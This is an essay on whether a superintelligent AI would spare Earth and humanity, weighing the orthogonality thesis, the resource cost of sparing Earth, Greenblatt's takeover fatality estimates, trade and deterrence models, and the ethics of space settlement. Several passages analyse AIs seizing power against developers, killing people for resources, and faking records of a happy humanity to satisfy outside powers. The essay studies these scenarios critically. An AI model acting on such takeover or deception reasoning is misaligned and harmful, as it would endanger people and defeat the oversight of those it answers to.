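### Does intelligence bring stewardship?

In the *Cosmic Stewardship Argument*, a short manuscript on the philosophy archive PhilArchive, Michael Haimes infers stewardship from intelligence. He gives six premises:

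1. Advanced intelligences, whether alien or artificial, are likely to have ethics that put sustainability and preservation first.
2. Philosophical and religious traditions treat stewardship as a universal moral principle.
3. Science supports the idea that ecosystems and cosmic systems need preservation to stay stable.
4. A being that could sustain itself at an advanced level would recognise that all life and systems depend on each other.
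5. Such beings would act as stewards and protect life, knowledge and order.
6. Humanity must adopt the same principles to prepare for meeting them.

He concludes that stewardship is a core ethical responsibility of advanced intelligences and of people.

Premise 1 assumes most of what the argument is meant to establish. Premise 2 describes human traditions, which developed among people who starve when the soil fails. The dependence in premises 3 and 4 runs mostly one way, since a machine orbiting the Sun doesn't need the forests that the Sun sustains. An AI could understand an ecosystem perfectly and still want its carbon for something else, so premise 5 needs a link between understanding a thing and caring about it, which Haimes doesn't provide.

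Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" denies any such link. The first premise of his case for expansion is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An agent with that skill and a desire to count grains of sand would count them extremely well, but the skill would not make it want something better. He thinks this could hold even if there are moral truths that every clever being would discover, because an agent might know that an act is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. He allows for small exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple mind to hold.

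Some philosophers think that anyone who really understands a moral truth is motivated by it. Haimes could agree with them, but he would then have to show that the truth is "preserve what exists" rather than, for example, "turn dead matter into happy lives".

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. That is enough to refute the claim in Haimes's abstract that superior minds "would inherently align" with stewardship, but it doesn't make an indifferent AI likely. To judge how likely one is, we have to look at how people train AI. Bostrom (2024), in the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, mentions the possibility that advanced societies with AI advisers tend to converge on shared values, but doesn't claim that they do.

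### Machines that need a cool planet

James Lovelock, who proposed Gaia theory, thought machines would protect life out of self-interest. The theory treats living things and their surroundings as a single system that keeps Earth habitable. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), adapted from his book *Novacene*, he expects electronic beings to design and build themselves from today's AI systems and to become thousands, then millions of times more intelligent than people. He calls them cyborgs, although they have no biological parts.

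Lovelock saw no reason to fear a war with cyborgs, because "initially at least" they would need organic life to keep Earth cool. Vegetation takes carbon dioxide out of the air and also cools its surroundings directly. According to NZ Herald, he compared a slate roof on a hot day with a nearby conifer, which cools itself by evaporating water. In the Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, he said that the cyborgs' own interests would oblige them to join people in keeping the planet cool.

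That need would last only while the machines lived on Earth and had no easier way to cool it. The Sun brightens by about 10% every billion years. A screen in space that blocked 9% of the sunlight heading for Earth would cancel out a billion years of brightening (1.1 × 0.91 ≈ 1). It would need roughly 11 million square kilometres of thin material, a little more than the area of Canada. An AI that could turn Mercury into a swarm of collectors could build the screen with little extra effort. According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, Lovelock thought the cyborgs would probably also use geoengineering to lower Earth's temperature.

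Lovelock's argument also gives an AI more reason to protect plankton than people. He imagined cyborg scientists exhibiting live humans, much as Londoners go to Kew Gardens to look at plants. He also wondered whether the final objective of intelligent life is to transform the cosmos into information, which would leave little room for forests.

### The price of sparing Earth

An AI that didn't need Earth would have to give something up to spare it. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius d is the distance to Earth, and Earth blocks a disc of radius R. The share that Earth intercepts is therefore

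πR²/(4πd²) = (R/2d)² = (6,371 km/299 million km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. This is the least that an AI enclosing the Sun would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight.

A simple gap in the swarm would lose more light, because the Sun is not a point. A gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres wide for the whole face of the Sun to shine on Earth, and about one part in 70,000 of the Sun's light would escape through it. The AI could catch most of that with more collectors farther out.

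If an AI surrounded the Sun with a swarm of solar collectors, leaving a gap for sunlight would not be enough to keep Earth habitable. A swarm inside Earth's orbit that gave off its waste heat evenly in all directions would bring Earth about as much energy as sunlight does now. Together with the sunlight coming through the gap, that heat would boil the oceans away. So the AI would also have to aim its radiators away from Earth or shield the planet from them.

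The price also depends on what the AI is short of.

| What the AI gives up | How much of the total it is |
|---|---|
| 100 watts for each of 8 billion people | 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output |
| Earth's matter, if the AI can use the Sun's matter too | 3 parts in a million of the Solar System's mass |
| Earth's matter, if the AI can use only rocky planets | About half |
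| One year's delay in leaving for other galaxies | 1 part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies |

An AI might want the Sun more for its matter than for its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. If the AI dismantled the Sun but spared Earth, Earth would need another source of light. Replacing all its sunlight for five billion years would take only the energy in about 1.5 parts in 10 trillion of the Sun's mass, assuming perfect conversion. The AI would give up more by leaving Earth's rock unmined, at least in the early years when it can mine planets but not stars.

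Sparing people would probably set an AI back more through delay than through lost sunlight. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would slow an AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually have, which fits Ord's figure for a year's delay. Running copies of people's minds on computers might take only a trillionth of those resources. Keeping people alive in a shelter would take more, and preserving Earth's environment would take more still. An AI with very little concern for people might therefore boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter.

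Paul Christiano also thinks that people worry too much about the Sun being enclosed. In a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, he calls it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrial growth would wreck Earth's climate. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, Earth's sunlight would barely change for about 28 of the 31 years it takes to dismantle Mercury. Most of the swarm is built at the end, so factories on Earth could do damage much sooner.

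### Would a little concern be enough?

Christiano argues in the same discussion that sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that even a tiny preference for or against them would matter more than anything the AI could gain from their atoms. An AI that reserved a billionth of the Sun's output for people would be setting aside twice the sunlight that Earth receives. He thinks humans use much more than a millionth of their resources to protect weaker creatures. Developers also train AIs on human writing and reward them for seeming kind, so he sees no good reason to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind than people.

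In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects a cruder argument, that the Solar System is so large that superintelligences will have no use for Earth. He replies that the businessman Bernard Arnault has $170 billion and still won't give you $77, although that is the same share of his fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault could easily afford it, but his wealth has very little to do with whether he wants to give you the money. If an AI did care about people, it wouldn't need a large Solar System to keep them alive, because their bodies need only 800 gigawatts in total, far less than the sunlight that falls on Earth.

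He is right, and Christiano's argument is consistent with his. An AI wouldn't want to spare what is already there just because doing so would take few resources, but even a weak desire to spare it could then be enough.

In the comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a copy of Yudkowsky's essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader notes that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, roughly 0.1% of his net worth. Giving $77 to everyone alive would take more than three times his fortune, but an AI has only one Earth to spare. Another commenter points out that people would be asking to keep something they already have, and compares them to the founder of a tiny company who loses it in a hostile takeover and asks the new owner for a $77 pension, a request most people would find hard to refuse.

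Others reply that humanity is only one of countless things an AI could spend resources on. Arnault's gifts, for example, go to his own causes, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame. One commenter compares Earth to a national park, and another objects that parks tend to be on land of low economic value. That objection is strongest for an AI still confined to the rocky planets, since Earth is about half their mass. An AI with access to billions of stars could more easily be generous, if people were still alive by then.

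The AI would also have to care specifically about the people who exist now. An AI that liked happy minds in general might use Earth's atoms to make far more of them. Soares thinks an AI might also care about people in a way that people would hate. He compares this to humans meeting a young alien species, whom he thinks they would sooner teach about friendship than simply grant its wishes. He agrees that an AI that really enjoyed having humans around would keep them, as people keep horses they no longer need for work, but he says nobody knows how to make an AI care in that way.

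An AI's tiny motives could also be cruel. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asks why an AI with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to kindness wouldn't have another trillionth devoted to enjoying power over others, in which case survival could be worse than death. Christiano's argument applies equally to a small wish to harm people, so it is a reason to think an AI's feelings about humans would decide their fate, but not that their fate would be good.

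Greenblatt has put numbers on all this, in what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He supposes that AIs have already seized nearly all power against their developers' intentions. He gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would fail:

- An impatient AI might mind even a month's delay.
- Several AIs in an industrial race might each be unable to afford any kindness.
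- An AI might simply never get round to such a minor priority, as large organisations often don't.

After some adjustments, Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 points of this, violence during the takeover for about 5, and an active wish to kill people for about 4. On average, he expects about half of all people to die. One reader who broadly accepted his reasoning gave only a 10% to 15% chance that the AIs would have even a slight motive to spare people. That lower estimate would make extinction far more likely. Most of the 10% to 15% came from the possibility of trade, in which aliens would reward an AI for keeping people alive. Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some powerful beings would care about human survival. The reader doubts it, because the aliens would have to want humans in particular to exist, rather than be content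 with a trillion happy beings somewhere else. The reader also gave only about a 1% chance that training would leave an AI with enough concern for people to spare them.

### Surviving with a sliver of the resources

Some participants in online discussions expect "permanent disempowerment", in which superintelligences take nearly everything but let humanity continue on a tiny share. Training on human writing might leave an AI with about as much concern for people as people would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't give the octopuses half the world, but they wouldn't let them die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources.

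On this view, life could be very good within the limits. A mature superintelligence would gain nothing from human labour, so it would have no reason to treat people as farmers treat chickens. Managing a small human world well would take it little more effort than managing it badly. But people could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, because they wouldn't have enough matter to build such minds. In the very distant future, when energy runs short, humanity's small store of it would limit how long anyone could live.

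Even a tiny share of the reachable universe might be enormous, since a billionth of its 20 billion galaxies is 20 galaxies. If the AI left humanity only the Solar System, that share would be about 5 parts in 10²², assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy. Proponents mostly have in mind a share closer to the Solar System than to 20 galaxies. One of them guesses that humanity has a 20% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of getting a substantial part of the reachable universe, and thinks most of the remaining probability is permanent disempowerment.

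The forms of human survival that would take an AI the fewest resources are survival only in a loose sense. An AI could scan everyone's brain, use Earth for raw material, and later simulate or rebuild the people. It could also skip the scanning and recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives, which would preserve a human future but kill everyone now alive. Neither would save other species unless the AI cared about them too.

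The AI would also have to stop people from building a rival. A superintelligence could do this without killing them, by assigning many small robot guards to each person and controlling every computer on Earth. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the danger from humans below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. That is plausible once the AI has factories across the Solar System. During the takeover, however, a weaker AI could find mass killing the safest course even if it would prefer to spare people.

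### Enclosed stars and nobody to enjoy them

*Losing the Future*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a much bleaker forecast. It suggests that in ten thousand years, machines might have enclosed all the stars in a region ten thousand light-years in radius to harvest their energy, while "nobody and nothing is happy about this".

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a feature of minds will be common in the distant future mainly if something wants it to be there. Their best guess is that consciousness isn't necessary for efficient thinking. The computer Deep Blue played chess without pleasure or pain, and adding them wouldn't have improved its game. An AI that started out conscious might remove its consciousness if that served its goals and it didn't value being conscious. They know of no law that makes the usual training methods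 produce a mind that cares about others and wants to keep caring. They put the chance that a superintelligence would value consciousness significantly below 50%, and the chance that it would value happy experiences lower still.

They present these as guesses, and the comparison with Deep Blue supports them only weakly. A machine can play chess without consciousness, but chess is a narrow task, and nobody knows whether a mind that had to understand itself and run an industry across many stars could do without consciousness too. Their point about wanting is stronger, because even if some of the AI's thinking had to be conscious, the AI would have no reason to make that thinking pleasant or to use more of it than the job required.

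Even an AI that values happiness might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, all repeating the same moment. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a tragedy compared with a future full of varied lives and people who care about each other.

This forecast could come true even if humanity were permanently disempowered. One living planet could survive in a galaxy where machines that felt nothing had enclosed 100 billion stars.

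### Restraint without kindness

An AI with no concern for people might still not attack them if doing so would leave it worse off. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people produce, such as zinc for paperclips. The AI trades with people if they can punish theft and would lose more by letting it go unpunished than by punishing it. Thompson then considers three cases in which people can't punish theft.

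**Rival AIs.** People who are robbed can move what they have left to another AI's territory, so the local AI may take a little each year instead of stealing everything.

**One permanent ruler.** People can't leave, but an AI that takes everything destroys their reason or ability to produce more, so it may tax them instead. Let S be what it gets by stealing everything, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T the yearly tax. If δ is the value today of one unit next year, taxing is at least as good when

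T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

If stealing brings in 100 units now and 10 a year afterwards, while taxing brings in 40 every year, the AI will tax as long as δ, the value it places on a unit received next year relative to one received now, is at least 2/3. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to tax.

If the AI is a raider with one chance to take, people produce only what they need to survive, so there is almost nothing to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance, and it will if it is patient enough. By the model's payoffs, people then do as well as in ordinary trade and better than under the taxing ruler.

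Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape. But the model leaves out the possibility that the AI replaces people. Suppose the AI's own machines could get 1,000 units a year from the same mines and sunlight. Replacing people would then be better for the AI than taxing them or stealing from them, and a more patient AI would have more reason to do it, since it would collect the extra output for longer.

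Thompson's defence is comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI might leave zinc production to people and save its computing power for harder problems. Yudkowsky accepts the principle but says it assumes that both parties survive and keep their land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. Similarly, for people to be worth keeping as suppliers, they would have to produce more from sunlight, by the AI's standards, than the AI could. People use about 20 terawatts of energy, while the sunlight reaching Earth delivers about 174,000.

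The model is therefore more convincing for the early years, when an AI still depends on human power stations and chip factories, than for the time when it can build a swarm around the Sun. People might use those early years to gain some lasting protection, but something would have to enforce the agreement after the AI stopped needing them.

### Norms among powerful agents

The enforcement might come from outside. In "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host", Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning the being or beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. The host could include distant civilisations, other superintelligences, a god, or whoever is running our world if it is a computer simulation. His main reasons are that the universe may be infinite, and so contain countless advanced civilisations, and that we may be living in a simulation.

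Members of the host might share norms, as countries share the Geneva Conventions. An AI from Earth could have prudent reasons to follow them, because it might one day meet stronger beings. It could also follow them for the benefit of beings it will never meet, if each side predicts how the other would behave and acts accordingly. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than people at working out what the norms are. It would probably obey them where that served its interests, but, in line with the orthogonality thesis, it would follow them for moral reasons only if it already had moral motives.

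A small chance of punishment could justify a lot of restraint. If an AI thought it had a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1% of everything for destroying its makers, its expected loss would be one part in 100 million, or 50 times what it would lose by waiting a year. Aliens who wanted humans to survive could also reward the AI for sparing them. Keeping humans alive could also be evidence that the AI can be trusted with weaker partners.

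But nobody knows what the norms are. Bostrom mentions that they might give more weight to powerful civilisations, or to those that came first, and neither rule obviously protects eight billion people on one planet. He also thinks that insisting on human interests above all may be the wrong attitude for a newcomer. If the host preferred that Earth's matter be used for something else, an obedient AI would comply. A selfish AI would look for the way to satisfy the host that used the fewest resources. Stored brain scans or convincing records of a happy humanity might be enough, since visitors who arrived a billion years later would find it hard to check what had happened.

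## Should anyone steer the universe?

The best-known argument for settling other galaxies is that they could support an enormous number of good lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost for each second that settlement is delayed. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, a large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed it has 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, the computers around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster could run 10³⁸. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, he also made an estimate using 10 billion biological people per star, which gives a loss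 of more than 10 trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because each second of delay loses a huge number of lives but only a tiny share of the total. If the resources would last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of their value. Raising the chance of ever using them by one percentage point gains a hundredth of that value, which is worth 10 million years of delay. Ord estimates that cosmic expansion causes one part in five billion of the galaxies to be lost each year, which would make the same percentage point worth 50 million years of delay. If rival civilisations surround Earth, it would still be worth about 3 million years.

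Bostrom therefore tells utilitarians to focus on reducing existential risk, the risk that something destroys Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limits its potential. His argument doesn't support expansion for its own sake, because an AI that filled every galaxy with unfeeling machines would waste as much as extinction would.

### Which views of value the argument needs

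Bostrom's argument assumes that one person's happiness doesn't count for less because many others are happy too, and that a life doesn't count for less because it comes later. He thinks both assumptions can be relaxed a little. If variety also matters, for example, the argument still works as long as some important part of what is good adds up across lives.

Even a slight discount for time changes how much delay safety can justify, though. At a discount rate of 0.01% a year, each year's delay loses 0.01% of the future's value, so a gain of one percentage point in safety would justify a delay of only about 100 years.

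The argument is simplest on the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. This view implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. An AI that followed the total view strictly might fill the galaxies with lives barely worth living if that gave the highest sum. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023), the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb doesn't think this refutes the total view. He distrusts intuitions about such cases and points to proofs that every theory of population has some consequence that seems wrong.

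Gottlieb also considers the average view, which ranks outcomes by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. He argues that this view also makes the long-run future enormously important, because future people could far outnumber everyone who has lived so far. The quality of their lives would then matter a great deal, but the view gives little reason to expand into space. Suppose 100 billion people have lived with an average well-being of 1, and everyone from now on will have a well-being of 2. A trillion future people on Earth would raise the average to 1.91, and filling all the galaxies could raise it no higher than 2.

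### Counting only people who will exist anyway

Some people think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. On these person-affecting views, someone who is never born loses nothing, because there is nobody to suffer the loss, so the unlived lives in Bostrom's calculation don't count.

Human extinction would still be terrible for people alive now. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that it would take an average of 40 years of life from each of about six billion people. He considered that loss similar in scale to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important without outweighing everything else.

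Speed becomes important if people alive today might live to benefit. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, since a breakthrough could end ageing. Someone with a person-affecting view then has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die during a delay. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Suppose that everyone who lived to see a safe superintelligence could live as long as they liked, and that superintelligence would probably turn out well even without a delay. One percentage point of safety would then be worth a delay of about 16 months, compared with 10 million years on the total view, so the two views can support opposite policies given the same facts about AI.

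Gottlieb finds a moderate version more plausible, in which creating a happy person counts for something but less than helping someone who already exists. If humanity has a 1% chance of lasting another billion years, with 10 billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is 10¹⁵. Even if each counts only a thousandth as much as someone alive now, together they count more than 100 times as much as the present population.

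### Giving priority to suffering

Gottlieb borrows a thought experiment from the researcher David Althaus to measure how heavily someone weighs suffering. In a hypothetical world, 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia, and you decide how many people the utopia must contain before you would be willing to create that world. Someone who answers 100 million weighs one person's extreme suffering as heavily as a million people's happiness, so they would think a settled universe worth having only if it contained more than a million happy people for each person suffering extremely.

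The size of the universe doesn't affect that comparison, because settling a thousand times as many galaxies in the same way multiplies both groups by a thousand. For someone who thinks no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, a galaxy of unfeeling machines would be better than a galaxy where everyone was happy except a few victims.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* compares preventing extinction to buying tickets in a lottery whose prizes are possible futures. Someone worried about suffering would rather improve the prizes. Another of the organisation's essays, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, warns that settling space would probably multiply suffering even if humans stayed in charge, for instance by spreading wild animals. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* draws on Ursula K. Le Guin's story about a joyful city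 that depends on keeping one child in misery, and argues that people who think the city shouldn't exist should also reconsider settling space, because almost any realistic future would be much worse.

Gottlieb is more hopeful because most people who cause suffering don't want it. Factory farms, for example, exist because they are the easiest way to get cheap meat. Meat grown from cells could meet the same demand without hurting animals, and space settlers would have a strong reason to develop it, since raising cattle in a colony is impractical. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) also expect the good in a settled future to outweigh the bad, on a total view. Nautilus' *Why Colonizing the Galaxy Is the Highest Good* accepts that settlers could make the universe worse than a lifeless one, but says that lives not worth living have been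 the exception on Earth.

That record looks good only if animals don't count. Factory farming grew as people became richer and more capable, so greater power doesn't reliably reduce suffering. An AI could also copy a useful but painful process across a galaxy because nobody had checked whether it hurt. The best reply to people who would leave space empty is that it may already contain suffering. If there are animals on other planets, they will go on starving and being eaten unless someone reaches them and helps.

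### War between the colonies

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settling space would lead to catastrophic wars, and that every second of delay is therefore desirable. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Torres concludes that settlement could make human annihilation more likely.

The argument comes from Thomas Hobbes, the 17th-century philosopher who thought that people without a government fight over scarce goods, out of fear, and for reputation. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres's premises are that peace in space would need an institution strong enough to keep order and that nobody could build one. The colonists would evolve into different species that found each other hard to understand, and they would be too far apart to share a government. They might also have weapons so powerful that threats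 of retaliation no longer kept the peace.

A government like those on Earth could not rule across interstellar distances. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on the Roman, Mongol, Russian and British empires, that a state can't govern places more than about three months away by message or six months away by army. A message to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take more than four years at the speed of light.

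But distance also removes many reasons to fight. Philosophical Disquisitions asks why colonists should care what their neighbours 200 light-years away are doing if they don't compete for anything. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, his reply to Torres, the astronomer Milan Ćirković writes that a weapon that could tear the Milky Way's stars apart would need about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. The operation would last tens of millions of years, giving the enemy plenty of time to prepare.

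Ćirković is less convincing when he says that minds no longer shaped by biology would leave aggression behind, because Hanson's argument about selection applies whatever the settlers are made of. If anyone could trigger vacuum decay, it would also take far less energy than tearing a galaxy apart, though Ćirković calls that possibility pure speculation.

The most direct reply to Torres is that colonies could keep order without a central government. Forethought's plan to put an enforcer on every probe would give each colony its own Hobbesian ruler from the start. The plan might fail, but peace could also fail on one crowded planet. Torres favours choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but that rule doesn't clearly support staying at home, where the worst outcomes include permanent tyranny and extinction.

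### The case for waiting

The political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020) makes the most thorough case against expansion within the Solar System. In *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, Milligan (2024) identifies four main worries. Weapons in space would make nuclear war more likely. Building and running large space infrastructure could push the world towards a single authoritarian state. Anyone able to steer an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it. A Mars colony might eventually fight a war with Earth that threatened civilisation.

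Deudney wants countries to reverse some space activities, regulate others and give up the most dangerous. He would keep satellites that monitor the planet. He thinks ambitious expansion into space will be undesirable for at least several centuries.

Milligan replies that the technology for throwing an asteroid is much the same as the technology for stopping one, so the danger might be greatest for a limited period and then fall. Gottlieb adds that defences spread around the Solar System could reach more asteroids sooner than defences on Earth alone. Milligan's strongest objection is that, even if Deudney is right about the danger, nobody has found a way to make rival states and companies give up space, just as nobody found a way to stop nuclear weapons from spreading after 1945. Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist, would answer the danger with a federal world government, but Deudney fears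 such a government too.

The usual argument for going sooner is that separate settlements protect humanity, because a disaster on one world would spare the others. This is true of asteroids and many plagues, but as Ord points out, a hostile superintelligence would probably reach the settlements too.

Deudney's advice is compatible with Bostrom's arithmetic, because a delay of a few centuries loses little. They would disagree about whether waiting makes people safer. Gottlieb tentatively concludes that people should settle space, but he isn't confident about the moral and factual assumptions behind that conclusion.

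### Leaving most of the cosmos alone

These arguments all judge the stars by what they could do for beings that feel. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston thought that lifeless places can matter for their own sake. In a 1986 essay on natural value in the Solar System, he described nature as creative even where nothing lives, since it has made volcanoes, ring systems and canyons. He argued that people should respect whatever has "formed integrity", and one of his rules was to respect any place distinctive enough that people naturally name it.

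Gottlieb thinks that only conscious beings can be better or worse off. On his view, a sterile planet can't have rights, and any Martian microbes would matter mainly to science. But he agrees that ringing Olympus Mons, the giant Martian volcano, with a roller coaster would be grotesque, as would filling the floor of the Grand Canyon with a shopping mall. He thinks the fault lies in the character of people who would do such a thing. This may rule out the roller coaster, but it doesn't obviously rule out taking the volcano's rock if someone needed it to keep a billion people alive.

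In 2019 the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and Milligan proposed that, as long as the space economy grows exponentially, people should use no more than an eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material and leave the rest as wilderness. They estimated that an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is still more than a million times Earth's known reserves of iron ore.

They chose an eighth because it leaves time to stop. At 3.5% growth a year, use doubles every 20 years, so an economy that had used an eighth would use everything in three more doublings, or 60 years. They thought people might reach the one-eighth limit in about 400 years. Self-replicating machines would leave much less time to stop. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury, most of the work happens in the last three of 31 years, so anyone who wanted a limit would have to build it into the machines before the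 work started.

A limit on quantity also can't protect particular places. Mercury has less than 3% of the mass of the rocky planets, so an AI could take all of it and stay well under a limit of one-eighth of their material. Protecting Mercury would require a rule like Rolston's.

An eighth is also easy to picture on the largest scale, because halving a sphere's radius leaves an eighth of its volume. An AI that stopped expanding about 8 billion light-years from Earth, half as far as light could ever get, would leave seven-eighths of the affectable universe as wilderness.

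The strongest objection to preservation is that, on the total view, seven-eighths of all possible happiness would never exist, for the sake of galaxies that nobody would ever visit. Leaving a galaxy alone also differs from leaving a forest standing. People can still decide to use the forest later, but a distant galaxy will pass out of reach for good, and its stars will burn out even if nobody touches them. Someone who agrees with Rolston can reply that a star doesn't need to be visited or last forever to be worth leaving alone. Someone who gives that reply even a little weight could set aside 1% of the reachable galaxies, about 200 million of them, and leave the rest for other purposes.

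### Carlsmith on the wish to control the future

Carlsmith asks whether there is something wrong with wanting to decide what the whole future will be like. In his 2024 essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, he describes an outlook among people who worry about AI that he calls "deep atheism". It is a distrust of nature, which doesn't care what happens to anyone, and of intelligence, which doesn't make a mind good. On this view, the future will be good only if somebody with good values takes control of it.

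This reasoning is hard to limit to AI. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI whose values were only slightly wrong could produce a future worth almost nothing, because a superintelligence would push those values to an extreme. But other people's values also differ slightly from one's own. Carlsmith asks why someone who accepts the argument about AI should entrust the universe to a neighbour, to their own descendants, or even to themselves after a thousand years of reflection. Without a good answer, each person has a reason to take control before someone else does.

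He also worries about the people and machines being controlled. C. S. Lewis warned in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that a generation able to shape human nature as it liked would hold power over all later generations. An AI with permanent goals could give a few people that power over galaxies. The AI might also be a conscious being whose makers chose its desires to suit themselves.

Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people should give up control. In his first essay, he recalls Timothy Treadwell, who spent summers among Alaskan grizzly bears and spoke of his love for them, until one killed and ate him in 2003. A stranger can be dangerous even to someone with a gentle attitude towards it. If people give up control, the future will instead be shaped by competition, accident or whoever is least reluctant to shape it. Some influence is also unavoidable. Parents, for example, shape their children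 whether they want to or not.

His answer is to judge minds by how they treat others as well as by what they want. An AI that made paperclips on its own land and left people alone would be an odd neighbour, but one that killed people for their atoms would wrong them as a human murderer would. He thinks people should meet the same standard by tolerating values they don't share and keeping their promises to weaker parties, including AIs.

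This is an attractive standard for neighbours, but it helps less with galaxies that have no owner. An agent could take every empty galaxy without crossing anyone's boundary and end up in charge of nearly everything. Tolerance also works best when no one is strong enough to ignore everyone else. It is hard to tolerate agents that would use their freedom to take away everyone else's, and Carlsmith's later concern about such "locusts" led him to accept some limits on what settlers may do.

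### Humanity, after a long reflection

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best. During this period, which he calls the Long Reflection, nobody would do anything irreversible on a cosmic scale. A reflection of 10,000 years would put only two in every million reachable galaxies out of reach.

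Making everyone wait would be difficult. Hanson objected in 2021 that only something like a world government could stop impatient people from acting for that long, and that such a government might never give up its power. If probes are easy to launch, one group that left early could settle much of the universe before the others finished thinking.

An AI might do the reflecting faster. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. But people would have to trust the AI's account of wishes they don't yet have.

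MacAskill supported a long reflection in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), though he doubted it would happen. He now uses the word "viatopia" for a more modest aim, a society that is well placed to reach an excellent future but isn't itself ideal.

### Many parties under an agreement

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would agree on the best values even after reflecting. They put more hope in bargaining between people who continue to disagree. For example, followers of Rolston could keep some galaxies untouched, while people who want as many happy lives as possible could fill others.

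People who give priority to preventing suffering would need a ban on cruelty that applied to everyone, because having a galaxy of their own would not help victims elsewhere. They could offer their share of the stars in return.

Bargaining goes wrong if someone can gain by threatening to create what others most want to prevent. It also leaves out anyone who can't take part, such as animals, future people and perhaps AIs. Of the three answers, it still protects best against one mistaken set of values, because no single party's mistake would affect the whole universe.

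### AI successors

Some people in the AI industry would let the machines decide. David A. Price calls them the "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay, which Landymore reports on in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Price's account of Google co-founder Larry Page, who argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong.

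Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, thinks AI will inevitably succeed humanity. In an interview that year, he gave four reasons: nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most resources and power. He added that people can choose whether to regard these beings as their offspring.

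Sutton's reasons at most support a prediction that succession will happen, and they don't show that it would be good. Page's view doesn't show this either, because the minds that won might be unconscious or want only growth.

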